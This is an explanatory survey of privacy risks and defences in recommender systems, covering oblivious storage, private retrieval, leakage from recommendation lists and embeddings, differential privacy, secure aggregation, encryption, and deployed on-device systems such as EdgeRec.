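Replacing one requested item with another changes d by at most one, so this expression changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The total that converts it into a probability changes by at most the same factor, so the probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1.

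For example, if 100 requests cover 30 distinct rows and ε is 1, the controller reads exactly 30 rows about 24% of the time. The rest of the time, it is equally likely to read too many, which wastes time, or too few, which means that some phones train on placeholder values. (Designers can also weight the formula to favour one kind of error over the other.)

### What FEDORA costs and what it leaves visible

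In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the random number of reads barely affected the quality of recommendations. They measured quality by AUC, so a higher AUC here is better for the user. On a MovieLens dataset, AUC was 0.710 when the model did not use viewing histories, 0.797 when it used them without hiding the number of distinct rows, and 0.796 with ε set to 1.

The main drawback of ORAM is the time it adds to each round. The researchers assumed that a round takes two minutes without ORAM and calculated the increase for tables of 10 million to 250 million rows.

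| Row requests per round | Conventional ORAM | FEDORA, ε = 0 | FEDORA, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 39–75% longer | 32–42% longer | 10–15% longer |
| 1,000,000 | 354–838% longer | 322–446% longer | 104–155% longer |

At 10,000 requests per round, even conventional ORAM added less than 5%. ORAM also needs 1.5 to 8 times as much storage as the table itself, and its frequent writes wear out solid-state drives. In the worst case, conventional ORAM would have worn out a drive in two days. With ε at 1, FEDORA made drives last at least 21 times as long, partly by postponing writes and skipping duplicate reads.

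The operator still sees which phones take part, how many rows they request in total and roughly how many of those rows are distinct. The number of rows a single phone requests could show that its owner is a heavy shopper. To prevent this, every phone can request the same number of rows, adding dummy rows or leaving out some real ones.

The value of ε applies to only one item in a person's history. For 100 items at once, an ε of 1 becomes an ε of 100, which guarantees essentially nothing. In practice, though, the operator sees only a blurred count for a large batch of requests, so it probably learns very little about any one person. The scheme by Niu and colleagues, in which phones request cover products, has a narrower guarantee. Liu and colleagues point out that it makes a real product hard to distinguish only from products that other people requested in the same round.

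FEDORA still requires trust in the controller, which receives every phone's requests in readable form. The design assumes sealed hardware with four kilobytes of protected memory, but the prototype ran on an ordinary desktop processor. Commercial products lack this protected memory, and FEDORA can run without it, but more slowly. FEDORA does not protect against some physical attacks, such as measuring the processor's heat, or against fake participants working with the operator.

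### Private retrieval and full downloads

Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a phone look up a row in a table without revealing which one. In a simple version, two companies each hold a copy of the table. If the phone wants row 3, it might send one company a random set of row numbers, such as 1, 3 and 5, and send the other the same set without row 3. Each company returns the sum of the requested rows, and the phone subtracts one sum from the other to get row 3. If the random set had not included row 3, the phone would have added it to the second set. Each company sees only a random set of rows, so neither can tell which row the phone wanted unless they share the sets they received.

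This method requires a lot of computation. For every row the phone requests, each company has to add up about half the table, or 1.3 gigabytes in the example above. The phone also has to send each company its random set, which takes one bit per row in the table, or 1.25 megabytes. Newer schemes make these messages much smaller, but the servers generally still have to work through the table.

The table compares the options for a phone that needs 100 rows of the 2.6-gigabyte table.

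| Method | Data the phone receives | Extra cost | What a server can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting the rows directly | 26 KB | None | All 100 items |
| Downloading everything | 2.6 GB | Storage on the phone | That the phone took part |
| Simple two-server PIR | 51 KB | 250 MB of uploads, and 128 GB of reading per company | How many rows the phone requested |
| FEDORA | 26 KB | ORAM and sealed hardware | How many rows phones requested, and roughly how many were distinct |

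Downloading everything hides the most, and it is a small download for a catalogue of a few thousand films. PIR suits phones that only need to look up embeddings to rank items, and Liu and colleagues cite an earlier system that used two-server PIR for this. PIR does not hide which rows a phone changes in training, so the phone would need another way to protect its upload.

### When the cloud searches for candidates

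Many services find candidates by searching for the item embeddings closest to a user's embedding. An operator could encrypt both kinds of embedding and rent a search service from another company. But *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the search provider sees an identifier for each result, it can learn about users' interests without decrypting anything.

The SAGE attack records which encrypted items appear in the same search results. For each pair of items, it divides the number of searches that returned both by the number that returned at least one. If two medical records always appear together, they score 1 and are probably about related conditions. SAGE uses these scores to group the items. To identify each group's topic, it needs outside information, such as the topics of a few items or an estimate of how common each topic is.

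Given the topics of 1% of items, SAGE correctly labelled between 28% and 84% of the items, depending on the dataset. On a set of news articles with four equally common topics, it correctly labelled 67% of the articles and 68% of the searches when given only how common each topic was, compared with 25% for guessing. With only that information, it did much less well on some other datasets. The tests used collections of text and images, not a working recommender, but the same pattern of shared results would arise in one.

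An operator that runs its own search doesn't need SAGE, because it knows which item each identifier refers to. PIR and oblivious methods can hide the results from the search service, but they add the overhead already described.

### What a recommendation list reveals about past clicks

Delivering recommendations can reveal the same interests that training on the phone kept private. The operator sees which product pages someone opens and what they buy or stream. Ranking on the phone can hide which candidates were rejected, but only if the app downloads content for those candidates too. With a shortlist of 100 products, fetching every thumbnail might take a few megabytes. If the app fetched only the ten it was about to display, the operator would learn the final list.

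Xin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure*, tested how much a recommendation list reveals. Their attacker sees ten items that a service has just shown someone and tries to identify the person's previous five clicks, without knowing how the recommender works or which of the ten items the person clicked. The attacker does need examples to learn from, which in the experiments were the lists and click histories of 80% of the users. The researchers tested the attack on other users.

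One neural network condenses the ten items into a short list of numbers, and another uses these numbers to guess the clicks, starting with the most recent. The table shows the best recall on answers from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and on MIND, a dataset of news reading.

| Dataset | Up to 25 guesses | Up to 50 guesses | Up to 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhihu | 15% | 24% | 37% |
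| MIND | 59% | 88% | 98% |

The paper reports these results as recall at 5, 10 and 20, but those are the numbers of guesses the attack makes for each of the five clicks. At 10 guesses per click, a recall of 88% means the attack finds an average of 4.4 of the five clicks with up to 50 guesses, so as many as nine in ten guesses could be wrong. This is still far better than picking 50 news articles at random, which would find about 0.15% of the clicks. The paper does not compare the attack with always guessing the most-read articles, which would be harder to beat because many people click on the same big stories.

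Xin and colleagues also tried replacing some of the displayed items with random ones. On Zhihu, replacing 20% of each list reduced the leakage by about 40% and kept about 80% of the recommendation accuracy. The 40% figure probably overstates the protection, because the attack was trained on unaltered lists, and an attacker who knew about the defence could train on altered ones.

An operator that produces the list in the cloud from its own records learns nothing new from it. The risk then comes from other people who obtain the list. Companies often guard click histories closely but share logs of what they displayed more widely, for example between departments. If the phone ranks items locally and reveals its final list, the operator is also a potential attacker.

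### Inferring traits from the list

Attackers can also infer traits from recommendation lists. RAPI, an attack by Zhang and Liu, predicts gender, age and occupation from someone's top 20 recommendations. An outside observer has only such lists and the traits of some other users. A better-equipped attacker also has other users' interaction histories and descriptions of the items. This attacker builds an imitation of the recommender, uses it to extend the target's list from 20 items to 50, and trains a classifier on the result.

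The table gives the best accuracy in each case on MovieLens-1M, along with the accuracy of always guessing the largest group.

| Trait | Largest group every time | Outside observer | Attacker with other users' histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (two groups) | 72% | 71% | 76% |
| Age (seven groups) | 35% | 35% | 47% |
| Occupation (21 groups) | 13% | 13% | 21% |

The outside observer did no better than someone who ignored the lists. The better-equipped attacker learned something, especially about age, but needed the histories and traits of 90% of the other users to get its best results. With 10% of each, its accuracy on age fell to 37%, barely above the baseline.

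Explanations can reveal more than recommendation lists. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) notes that an assistant may disclose something from a person's private history when it explains a recommendation. The paper also warns that disclosures that are harmless individually can be revealing in combination. For instance, a search for candidates, a set of thumbnails and the time someone spends on a page may together show what the person wanted and what they decided against.

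### Designs that keep only some features local

Some systems train or rank on the phone using only the data their designers consider sensitive, and leave the rest in the cloud. How much privacy this provides depends mostly on which data the designers count as sensitive.

*PriCoRec* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of choosing adverts between the cloud and the phone. The cloud finds 1,000 candidates and narrows them to 100 using data it is allowed to hold. It sends these to the phone with a relevance score for each, and a smaller model on the phone ranks them using the scores and the local data. In tests on one dataset, the whole process took 10.3 milliseconds, compared with 11.6 for a version that ran entirely in the cloud. On another, it was slightly slower.

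The paper defines local data as traits such as age and gender plus detailed records of behaviour. But for two of its three datasets, the experiments keep only profile traits on the phone and treat the behaviour data as available to the cloud, where the operator could try to infer the missing traits from it. The paper explains where the phone's model runs, but not how it could learn from local traits without someone collecting them for training.

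Keeping more data on the phone makes it harder for the cloud to choose good candidates, and the phone cannot recover adverts that the cloud has discarded. Even with a method for making the candidates more varied, only between 48% and 68% of the adverts that people clicked were among the 100 candidates.

Singh (2026), in *Building a privacy-preserving Federated Recommender system for mobile devices*, splits the work between cloud and phone differently. The cloud uses a person's preferences within the app to produce a shortlist, and the phone re-ranks it using sensitive information about their situation. The phone also trains the re-ranking model and sends back updates. Singh tested the approach on MovieLens, on a public set of phone-sensor readings labelled by activity, and on private data from a pilot. Singh also built a software library for Android and iOS.

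This design treats preference data as non-sensitive, even though Narayanan and Shmatikov inferred a man's politics from his Netflix ratings. The design may still help an app that would otherwise upload location or movement data, but it does not hide interaction data from the operator.

The table lists what each design keeps on the phone and what the operator or its servers still receive.

| Design | Stays on the phone | Still reaches the operator or its servers |
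|---|---|---|
| PriCoRec, tests on two datasets | Profile traits | Behaviour history and requests for adverts |
| PriCoRec, test on the third dataset | User history and traits | The context of each request |
| Singh's system | Sensitive phone signals | Preference data, and updates to the re-ranking model |
| The agents by Long, Huang and colleagues | Raw interaction history | A written summary of habits, and a cleaned-up request |
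| FEDORA | The raw training data | Row requests and gradients, which only the sealed controller can read |

In all of these designs, the operator may also learn what people open or buy. For example, an advertising service that charges per click needs some way to count clicks.

### Matching embeddings back to items

*Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) shows that item embeddings are often readable when they come from a language model that has processed the items' descriptions. A phone or company that sends such embeddings instead of titles to hide the items may therefore still reveal them.

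The attacker collects titles or descriptions of possible items from public sources and runs them through the same language model to get an embedding for each. The attacker then compares these with the exposed embedding using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and guesses the item with the highest score.

The researchers scored the attack by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct item always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Random guessing among 5,000 candidates would score about 0.002. The table gives the range of scores across six language models.

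| Text behind the exposed embeddings | Films, attacker has titles | Films, attacker has descriptions | Books, attacker has titles | Books, attacker has descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title and description | 0.91–0.99 | 0.65–0.73 | 0.64–0.90 | 0.49–0.86 |
| Description only | 0.69–0.88 | 0.61–0.73 | 0.34–0.59 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Description without names or other identifying details | 0.06–0.09 | 0.32–0.37 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.32–0.39 |

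A language model wrote the attacker's descriptions independently, so the attack matches meaning and does not need copied text. Removing names weakened the attack, especially when the attacker had only film titles, but it also made the recommender's predictions less accurate.

The attack can also help identify people. An attacker who knows a few films that someone has rated can look for the anonymous user whose rated films have the most similar embeddings. In tests on MovieLens, a small number of ratings was often enough to find the right user. This extends the attack on Netflix's records to data that lacks film titles as well as users' names.

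The attacker has to know which language model produced the embeddings. In a preliminary test, Beková and Alves could identify the right model from a small set of candidates. The attack does not directly apply to embeddings trained only on clicks, because these have no text to match. In ordinary federated training, the attack is unnecessary because the server already has a record of which item each row represents.

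### Exposure on the phone

Keeping interaction data on the phone makes the phone's security more important. Android and iOS run each app in a sandbox, which normally stops it from opening another app's files, such as the history a shopping app has stored.

However, other apps may learn similar things from data the user has let them access. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app that asks for access to contacts, photos, calendars and location, and sends a sample to language models. The sample contained the phone's current location and up to ten photos, 5,000 contacts, and 5,000 calendar entries and reminders. In a study with 465 participants, the models often made accurate and intrusive inferences about the participants and people they knew. The app was designed to favour screenshots when selecting photos, and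 a screenshot could easily show an order confirmation or a page of recommendations.

The sandbox also does not protect people from the recommender app itself. The operator writes the app, which can read its own local history and upload it. Google and Apple require developers to declare what data their apps collect and share, but Radway and colleagues point out that neither company can check what happens on a developer's servers. Users therefore have to trust the operator to keep its promise of on-device training in every update.

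Malware that breaks out of its sandbox could read the interaction data, the user embedding and any updates waiting to be sent. Encrypted storage protects a lost phone while it is locked, but it does not help against a partner or employer who can unlock it. That person could open the app and see the recommendations, wherever the model was trained. Local training adds to the risk if the phone stores older or more detailed records than the app displays. An app can reduce this risk by deleting interactions after training on them, although the user embedding will still reflect the person's tastes.

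## What noise, secure aggregation and encryption buy, and what they cost

Attacks such as RAIFLE work because the server receives each phone's exact update. Phones can add random noise to their updates, or use cryptography to show the server only a total over many phones. Cryptography leaves that total exact, so the total can still reveal an unusual interaction. Noise can protect the total too, but it makes recommendations worse.

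### What differential privacy guarantees

FEDORA uses differential privacy to blur a single number, the count of rows it reads. The same idea can cover a whole update or a whole trained model. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except for the data that needs protecting. A randomised procedure M, such as a training run with added noise, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

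P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Any result must therefore be nearly as likely without the protected data as with it, and ε sets how close the two probabilities must be. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana's data went into a model. If δ is zero, nothing in the model can raise that estimate above e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε). This limit is 73% for an ε of 1, 99.3% for 5 and 99.995% for 10, though a real attacker may fall far short of it.

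The parameter δ allows a small probability of exceeding the limit. It should be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of users. Otherwise, an operator could publish the full history of one randomly chosen user and still meet the definition, with ε at zero and δ at 1/n.

We can't interpret an ε without knowing how much data may differ between x and x′. In *Privacy-Preserving Matrix Factorization for Recommendation Systems using Gaussian Mechanism* (2023), the datasets differ by a single rating, so the guarantee hides whether Ana rated one particular film. In *Private Alternating Least Squares* (2021), Chien, Jain and colleagues protect all of a user's ratings. They describe this as much harder but critical, because one person's ratings are correlated and can together identify that person.

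Differential privacy that protects whole users limits both kinds of membership inference that He and colleagues distinguish, which test whether a person or a single interaction was in the training data. If it protects only single interactions, it gives a weak limit on tests for a person, because the ε values add up across that person's history, as they do in FEDORA.

### Clipping and adding noise

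Noise can reliably hide a contribution only if the contribution's size is limited. Training programs enforce a limit C by clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than C to length C without changing its direction. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, stays the same.

The program then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ × C. The program divides the noisy total by the number of gradients and uses the result to update the model. This method is called differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD.

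A larger σ gives a smaller ε, but ε grows with the number of training steps because each step reveals something new. Software called a privacy accountant tracks the total. Using a random sample of the data at each step slows this growth, because an observer can't be sure whose data was used. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy, describes this sampling as a way to get better accuracy for the same privacy.

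Noise is a particular problem for recommenders because it has to cover every item's embedding, including those of items the user never touched. Otherwise, the zeros would show which items were in the update. With 64 numbers per film, the 1,682 films in MovieLens-100K need 107,648 random numbers. If C and σ are both 1, one person's clipped update has a length of at most 1, while the noise has a length of about 328.

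*Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (Parsarad and Wagner, 2025) mentions a faster method called EANA, which adds noise only to nonzero gradients. Its guarantee holds only if the attacker sees only the finished model, so EANA would not protect an update from the server that receives it.

### Who adds the noise

With central noise, a trusted party adds up the exact updates and then adds noise once. With local noise, each phone adds noise to its own update before sending it, so users don't have to trust anyone else with the exact update.

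If noise with standard deviation s is enough to protect one update, a trusted party can add that amount once to the sum of n updates. If each phone adds the noise separately, the variances add up to n × s², so the noise in the sum has standard deviation √n × s. With 10,000 phones, that is 100 times the standard deviation of the noise the trusted party would add.

Recruiting more users narrows the gap very slowly. In an average of n updates, the noise has a standard deviation of s/n when added centrally and s/√n when added locally. It would therefore take a million users with local noise to match the accuracy of central noise with 1,000.

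Distributed noise is a compromise in which each phone adds only s/√n, so that the total comes to s. The amount on each phone is too small to protect an update by itself, so the server must see only the sum. For 10,000 phones, the options compare like this:

| Type of noise | Added by each phone | Total in the sum | Who could read individual updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | None | s | The trusted party |
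| Local | s | 100s | Nobody |
| Distributed | 0.01s | s | Nobody, as long as the server sees only the sum |

*SoK* excludes purely local noise from its comparison because such noise gives less accurate results, but it includes systems that shuffle reports from many users to get guarantees like those of central noise.

### Local noise against label guessing

Yuan and colleagues added noise to the item embeddings that phones returned and repeated their attack. Each cell below gives the attack's F1 score, then the hit rate. Random guessing gives an F1 score of about 0.20. The hit rate is the share of users for whom the system put a held-out item in its top ten recommendations.

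| System and data | No noise | Noise of 0.001 | Noise of 0.01 | Noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-NCF, MovieLens-100K | 0.59, 37% | 0.55, 33% | 0.40, 30% | 0.25, 17% |
| Fed-NCF, Steam-200K | 0.67, 66% | 0.60, 59% | 0.33, 45% | 0.22, 22% |
| Fed-NCF, Amazon | 0.65, 22% | 0.63, 20% | 0.29, 15% | 0.21, 12% |
| Fed-LightGCN, MovieLens-100K | 0.39, 41% | 0.38, 39% | 0.28, 37% | 0.24, 31% |
| Fed-LightGCN, Steam-200K | 0.60, 69% | 0.57, 70% | 0.34, 69% | 0.22, 51% |
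| Fed-LightGCN, Amazon | 0.43, 18% | 0.35, 17% | 0.26, 17% | 0.22, 16% |

With Fed-NCF, enough noise to stop the attack also made the recommendations much worse. Noise of 0.1 lowered the attack's F1 score to between 0.21 and 0.25, but cut the hit rate by 44% to 67%. Fed-LightGCN's recommendations suffered much less. On the Steam data, noise of 0.01 cut the F1 score from 0.60 to 0.34 with almost no effect on the recommendations, and even noise of 0.1 reduced the hit rate by only 13% to 26% across the three datasets.

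Yuan and colleagues favour their regularisation defence and conclude that local noise works only when it badly damages recommendations. Their Fed-NCF results support this conclusion, but local noise did considerably better with Fed-LightGCN.

Noise of 0.001 had little effect partly because it is small compared with the updates. At a step size of 0.001, twenty passes of Adam can move each number in an embedding by a few hundredths. Noise of 0.1 is larger than that change. But the low scores apply only to this attack, because one that combined the 64 numbers in each embedding well could average out some of the noise.

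The noise levels in the table are standard deviations and do not correspond to any ε unless the updates have a maximum size. The test also provides little evidence on whether noise hides which items are in an update, because the attacker apparently still had the list of items at the highest noise level. The F1 scores level off just above 0.20, the chance level for someone who already has the list, whereas guessing at random from the entire Steam catalogue would score below 0.01.

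### Local noise against RAIFLE

Pham and colleagues tested RAIFLE against local noise with δ at 10⁻⁸ and four values of ε. The table shows the attack's AUC, where 0.50 is chance.

| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 20 | ε = 100 | ε = 500 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, MovieLens-100K | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Recommendation, Steam-200K | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Web search, MQ2007, tampered features | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
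| Web search, MSLR-WEB10K, tampered features | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Image ranking, ResNet18, tampered images | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

On MovieLens, RAIFLE did only slightly better than chance at an ε of 100, even though that setting formally guarantees almost nothing (e^100 has 44 digits). The guarantee is much weaker than the measured protection because it has to cover the worst case, including an attacker who knows everything except the one fact in question, whereas RAIFLE had to infer the user embedding and every label at once. Noise at this level can therefore stop a particular attack but offers little assurance against a better one.

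Each ε also covers only one update, so the total ε is higher for someone whose phone takes part in many rounds. London's attack on personalised models exploits this by repeating its requests and averaging out the noise. To maintain a guarantee, a phone has to track its total ε and stop responding once it reaches a set limit.

Pham and colleagues refer readers to Yuan and colleagues for the effect of noise on recommendation quality. The two teams' results are roughly comparable because both used similar neural recommenders with the same embedding size and number of passes. Pham and colleagues assumed that changing a user's data could move an update by at most 0.1, in which case noise of 0.01 corresponds to an ε of about 105 and noise of 0.1 to an ε of about 6. By this comparison, adding enough noise to bring RAIFLE close to chance on MovieLens would reduce Fed-NCF's hit rate from 37% to about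 30%. If real updates can move further than 0.1, the true values of ε are higher.

The researchers did measure how much the noise reduced ranking quality for web search on MSLR-WEB10K, using NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant results near the top. A linear model scored 0.315 without noise, 0.298 at an ε of 100 and 0.228 at an ε of 1. A neural network fell from 0.282 without noise to 0.228 even at an ε of 500, and scored only slightly lower at an ε of 1. Practical systems often use a local ε in the hundreds to keep their models useful.

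### How secure aggregation works

Secure aggregation lets a server add up many updates without seeing any individual one. In a common version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates.

Suppose three phones have the values 3, 5 and −2. The first and second phones share the mask 40, the first and third share −17, and the second and third share 8. In each pair, the earlier phone adds the mask and the later one subtracts it:

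| Phone | Calculation | Server receives |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 + 40 − 17 | 26 |
| Second | 5 − 40 + 8 | −27 |
| Third | −2 + 17 − 8 | 7 |
| Total | 3 + 5 − 2 | 6 |

Real protocols draw masks from a huge range and use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so each masked number looks random. If a phone loses its connection, its masks could be left in the total. To prevent this, phones share encrypted fragments of their secrets in advance, and enough of the remaining phones can together help the server remove the leftover masks.

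With secure aggregation, a curious server sees only the sum of users' updates, so it has no individual update to compare with a simulation. This blocks both the attack by Yuan and colleagues and RAIFLE in their basic forms. The model loses almost no accuracy, because the sum is correct apart from rounding.

The main drawback of secure aggregation is the amount of data each phone must upload. If a phone sent masked values only for the embeddings it had used, it would reveal which ones they were, so in the simplest version it must send a masked value for every number in the item table. For the earlier example's ten-million-item catalogue, that means uploading about 2.6 gigabytes per round.

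*SecEmb* (2025) proposes avoiding these uploads by using two servers. The phone turns each non-zero number in its update into a function that returns that number for one item and zero for all others. It splits this function into two compact pieces and sends one to each server. Each server uses its piece to calculate a share of the update for every item, then adds up the shares from all phones. Combining the two servers' totals gives the sum of the updates. Neither server alone can identify a phone's items, but the two could if they pooled the pieces they received.

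Even a correctly protected sum can leak information when the catalogue is large. If 100 phones each train on 100 items out of ten million, many of the obscure items will appear in only one phone's update. The sum then contains that phone's exact gradients for those items. In a dot-product model that takes one step per round, all of a phone's item gradients lie along its user embedding. The server might therefore group items by gradient direction and recover partial item lists without user names. Someone with outside knowledge could then identify some of the users, as happened with the Netflix records. This is a deduction from the gradient formula, not an experimental result, and neural scoring or several local steps would make the grouping harder.

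### Secure aggregation against a tampering server

A tampering server can make the sum contain only one person's update. In the web-search attack by Pham and colleagues, the server sends the target features filled with random noise and sends everyone else features set to zero. As in fingerprinting, the zeros produce zero gradients, so the other phones add nothing to the sum. The protocol still hides the individual updates, but the sum is now the same as the target's update.

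The researchers tested this on MQ2007 with four queries per phone, first without noise and then with each phone adding local noise before aggregation. The table shows the attack's AUC against the linear model. Each ε applies to a single phone's noise.

| Participants | ε = 100 | ε = 300 | ε = 500 | ε = 700 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
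| 500 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Adding participants helped a great deal, but only when the phones added noise, because the other phones still contributed theirs even though their gradients were zero. This distributed noise masked the target's update with √n times the noise of a single phone. If 1,000 phones each use an ε of 700, which would be nearly useless alone, the noise in the sum is equivalent to an ε of about 6 for the target, with δ again at 10⁻⁸.

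The protection depends on the other participants being real. If the server controls 999 of the 1,000 phones, it can leave out their noise, and the target's ε returns to 700. Users therefore need assurance about who else is taking part or about the software that combines the updates. Trusted hardware may provide that assurance.

These results are for search ranking. Pham and colleagues did not run the same test on a recommender with item embeddings.

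### Homomorphic encryption

Chai and colleagues proposed homomorphic encryption to stop gradients from leaking information. It is another way to show the server only a total. In the Paillier scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers produces an encryption of the sum of the original numbers. Phones can therefore encrypt their updates, the server can combine them, and someone with the key can decrypt the total.

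The server must not have the key, or it could decrypt the individual updates. If all the phones share one key, a single phone that cooperates with the server can expose every phone's updates. Schemes that split the key among several parties avoid this but need more coordination.

Encryption also makes the updates much larger. With a typical 2,048-bit Paillier key, each encrypted number takes 512 bytes instead of 4. The item embeddings for MovieLens-100K would grow from about 0.4 to 55 megabytes, although packing several numbers into one encrypted value can reduce this.

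Knowing that a system shares "encrypted" data is of little use without knowing what the server can calculate from it. *Federated User Behavior Modeling for Privacy-Preserving LLM Recommendation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisations share encrypted item-text embeddings, which a server then clusters. Ordinary encryption would make this clustering impossible. A scheme that allows it may reveal which items are similar, and the SAGE attack showed that this can be enough to infer their topics.

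### Adding noise to cloud training

Encryption and secure aggregation protect the training process but not the finished model. Noise added centrally can protect the model, and it works equally well when the operator trains in the cloud on data it already has.

*Fast Differentially Private Matrix Factorization* (2015) proposed releasing only the protected item embeddings and giving each user a local recommender. This is the same division between shared and private embeddings that federated recommenders later used. Chien and colleagues, who work at Google, developed a more accurate method called DPALS. It repeats two steps:

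1. It holds the item embeddings fixed and calculates each user's embedding from that person's ratings. This step adds no noise, because only that user will see the resulting recommendations.
2. It holds the user embeddings fixed and recalculates the item embeddings. For each item, this requires two totals over the people who rated it: one of products between the numbers in their user embeddings, and one of their ratings times those embeddings. The program adds noise to both totals.

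DPALS clips user embeddings and uses at most k ratings per person to limit each person's influence. The noise must grow in proportion to the square root of k times the number of repetitions, so a method that converges quickly has a large advantage. The best private models used one to three repetitions, compared with 15 for the versions without noise.

The table shows results on two larger MovieLens datasets, with about 137,000 and 70,000 users. The privacy guarantee at each ε covers a person's whole history. Recall is roughly the share of held-out films that appeared in the top 20 recommendations. Rating error is in stars.

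| ε | Recall, MovieLens-20M | Rating error, MovieLens-10M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 0.940 |
| 5 | 33.3% | 0.873 |
| 10 | 33.7% | 0.853 |
| 20 | 34.4% | 0.837 |
| No noise | 36.0% | 0.785 |

At an ε of 1, the private model lost only 13% of its recall, although a more sophisticated model without noise reached a recall of 41.4%. Most of the loss probably falls on less popular films. A film's totals get the same amount of noise whether 20 people rated it or 20,000, so embeddings are much less reliable for films with few ratings. At an ε of 1, the best MovieLens-20M model learned embeddings for only about 1,000 of the 20,108 films (5%).

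Choosing each person's least popular films when applying the limit on ratings reduced the rating error from 0.870 to 0.854 at an ε of 10. Some of the error comes from the limit itself, which raised the error of a model without noise from 0.785 to 0.812.

The stated guarantees don't account for the privacy lost by using the data to choose the best settings. On MovieLens-20M, δ was 1/n, which is too large to rule out exposing one person's full history. A company using this method would need to account for that loss and choose a smaller δ, which would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

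Parsarad and Wagner give more recent figures for four types of recommender on MovieLens-1M and Yelp. With DP-SGD at an ε of about 1, neural collaborative filtering, the model behind Fed-NCF, lost less than 10% of its ranking quality. Two forms of matrix factorisation lost more. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs people's histories, was the most sensitive. People who mainly liked unpopular items got the worst rankings in nearly every setting.

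These results are not directly comparable with those for DPALS, because Parsarad and Wagner clip the gradient of each interaction separately, so an ε of 1 protects one interaction. Their average MovieLens user has more than 100 interactions in the training data, so the same noise gives almost no formal protection for a user's whole history. Private training can also take much longer. One pass of neural collaborative filtering went from 70 to 107 seconds on MovieLens, and from 28 to 1,266 seconds on Yelp.

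They also tested local noise that randomises which items a person appears to have chosen. By their formula, an ε of 1 gives each real choice a 73% chance of being kept and every other item a 27% chance of being added. An average MovieLens user would then report about 100 films they had chosen and 840 they had not. Even so, local noise gave better rankings than DP-SGD in several tests, and ranking quality changed little with ε.

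That seems to contradict the √n argument, but Parsarad and Wagner caution that the two kinds of ε may not be comparable. They also write that the method perturbs only positive feedback. If that means the program never added fake items, then every film it reported was real and the stated guarantee would not hold.

A private model limits what other users can learn from its item embeddings, including by inferring purchases from lists of related items, as Calandrino and colleagues did. Their attack compared lists over time, so the operator has to count every new release of the model towards the total ε. The guarantee does not cover a person's own recommendations, which DPALS calculates from their exact history. Someone who obtains those recommendations could still try to infer recent clicks from them, as Xin and colleagues did. Ranking on the phone can keep the recommendations private, but the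 operator still has the full histories it used for training.

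## Deployed systems, verifiable servers and the legal status of updates

Taobao and Kuaishou both rank items on people's phones, but they train their models in the cloud on logs that the phones send back. Apple and Brave have built news recommenders that keep more data on the device. Phones do not return updated item embeddings in either of these systems, unlike in most of the federated systems that researchers have attacked.

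### Ranking on the phone, training in the cloud

Alibaba's marketplace Taobao began ranking products on phones to respond to shoppers faster. *EdgeRec* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the cloud could take up to a minute to register a shopper's latest actions, and couldn't reorder a page it had already sent. With EdgeRec, the cloud sends 100 candidate products instead of 50, and the phone reorders the ones it hasn't shown yet whenever the shopper clicks a product, deletes one or scrolls past several without clicking. In live tests, clicks rose by up to 8.9% and sales by up to 10.9%.

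EdgeRec uses detailed data on behaviour, such as how fast someone scrolls past a product, how long it stays on the screen and whether they contact customer service. Gong and colleagues write that processing this data on the phone eases privacy concerns "to a certain extent". But the phone also sends logs to the cloud, where Taobao turns them into training examples. The model learns from these behaviours, so the logs must contain them in some form. Moving the ranking onto phones may therefore have led Taobao to collect more detailed data.

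EdgeRec handled most of the traffic on Taobao's home page in 2020, and *On-Device Model Fine-Tuning with Label Correction in Recommender Systems* (2022) still describes it as part of the app. That paper proposes fine-tuning the model on each phone, but the researchers ran their Taobao experiments offline, using a week of data collected from 30,682 users.

Taobao's more recent work puts a small language model on the phone. *RecGPT-Mobile* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that uses a shopper's recent clicks and purchases to generate the search they are likely to want next. The phone sends this query to a retrieval service, which returns matching products. In a month-long test on tens of millions of users, payments rose by an average of 2.7%.

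The history behind a query can stay on the phone, but the query may still reveal the most sensitive thing in that history. If someone has been looking at prenatal vitamins and their phone requests cots, the request could reveal a pregnancy even though the server never receives the clicks. Central records also supplied 80% of the model's training examples, with 60% from purchase and search logs and 20% from data on which products people buy together.

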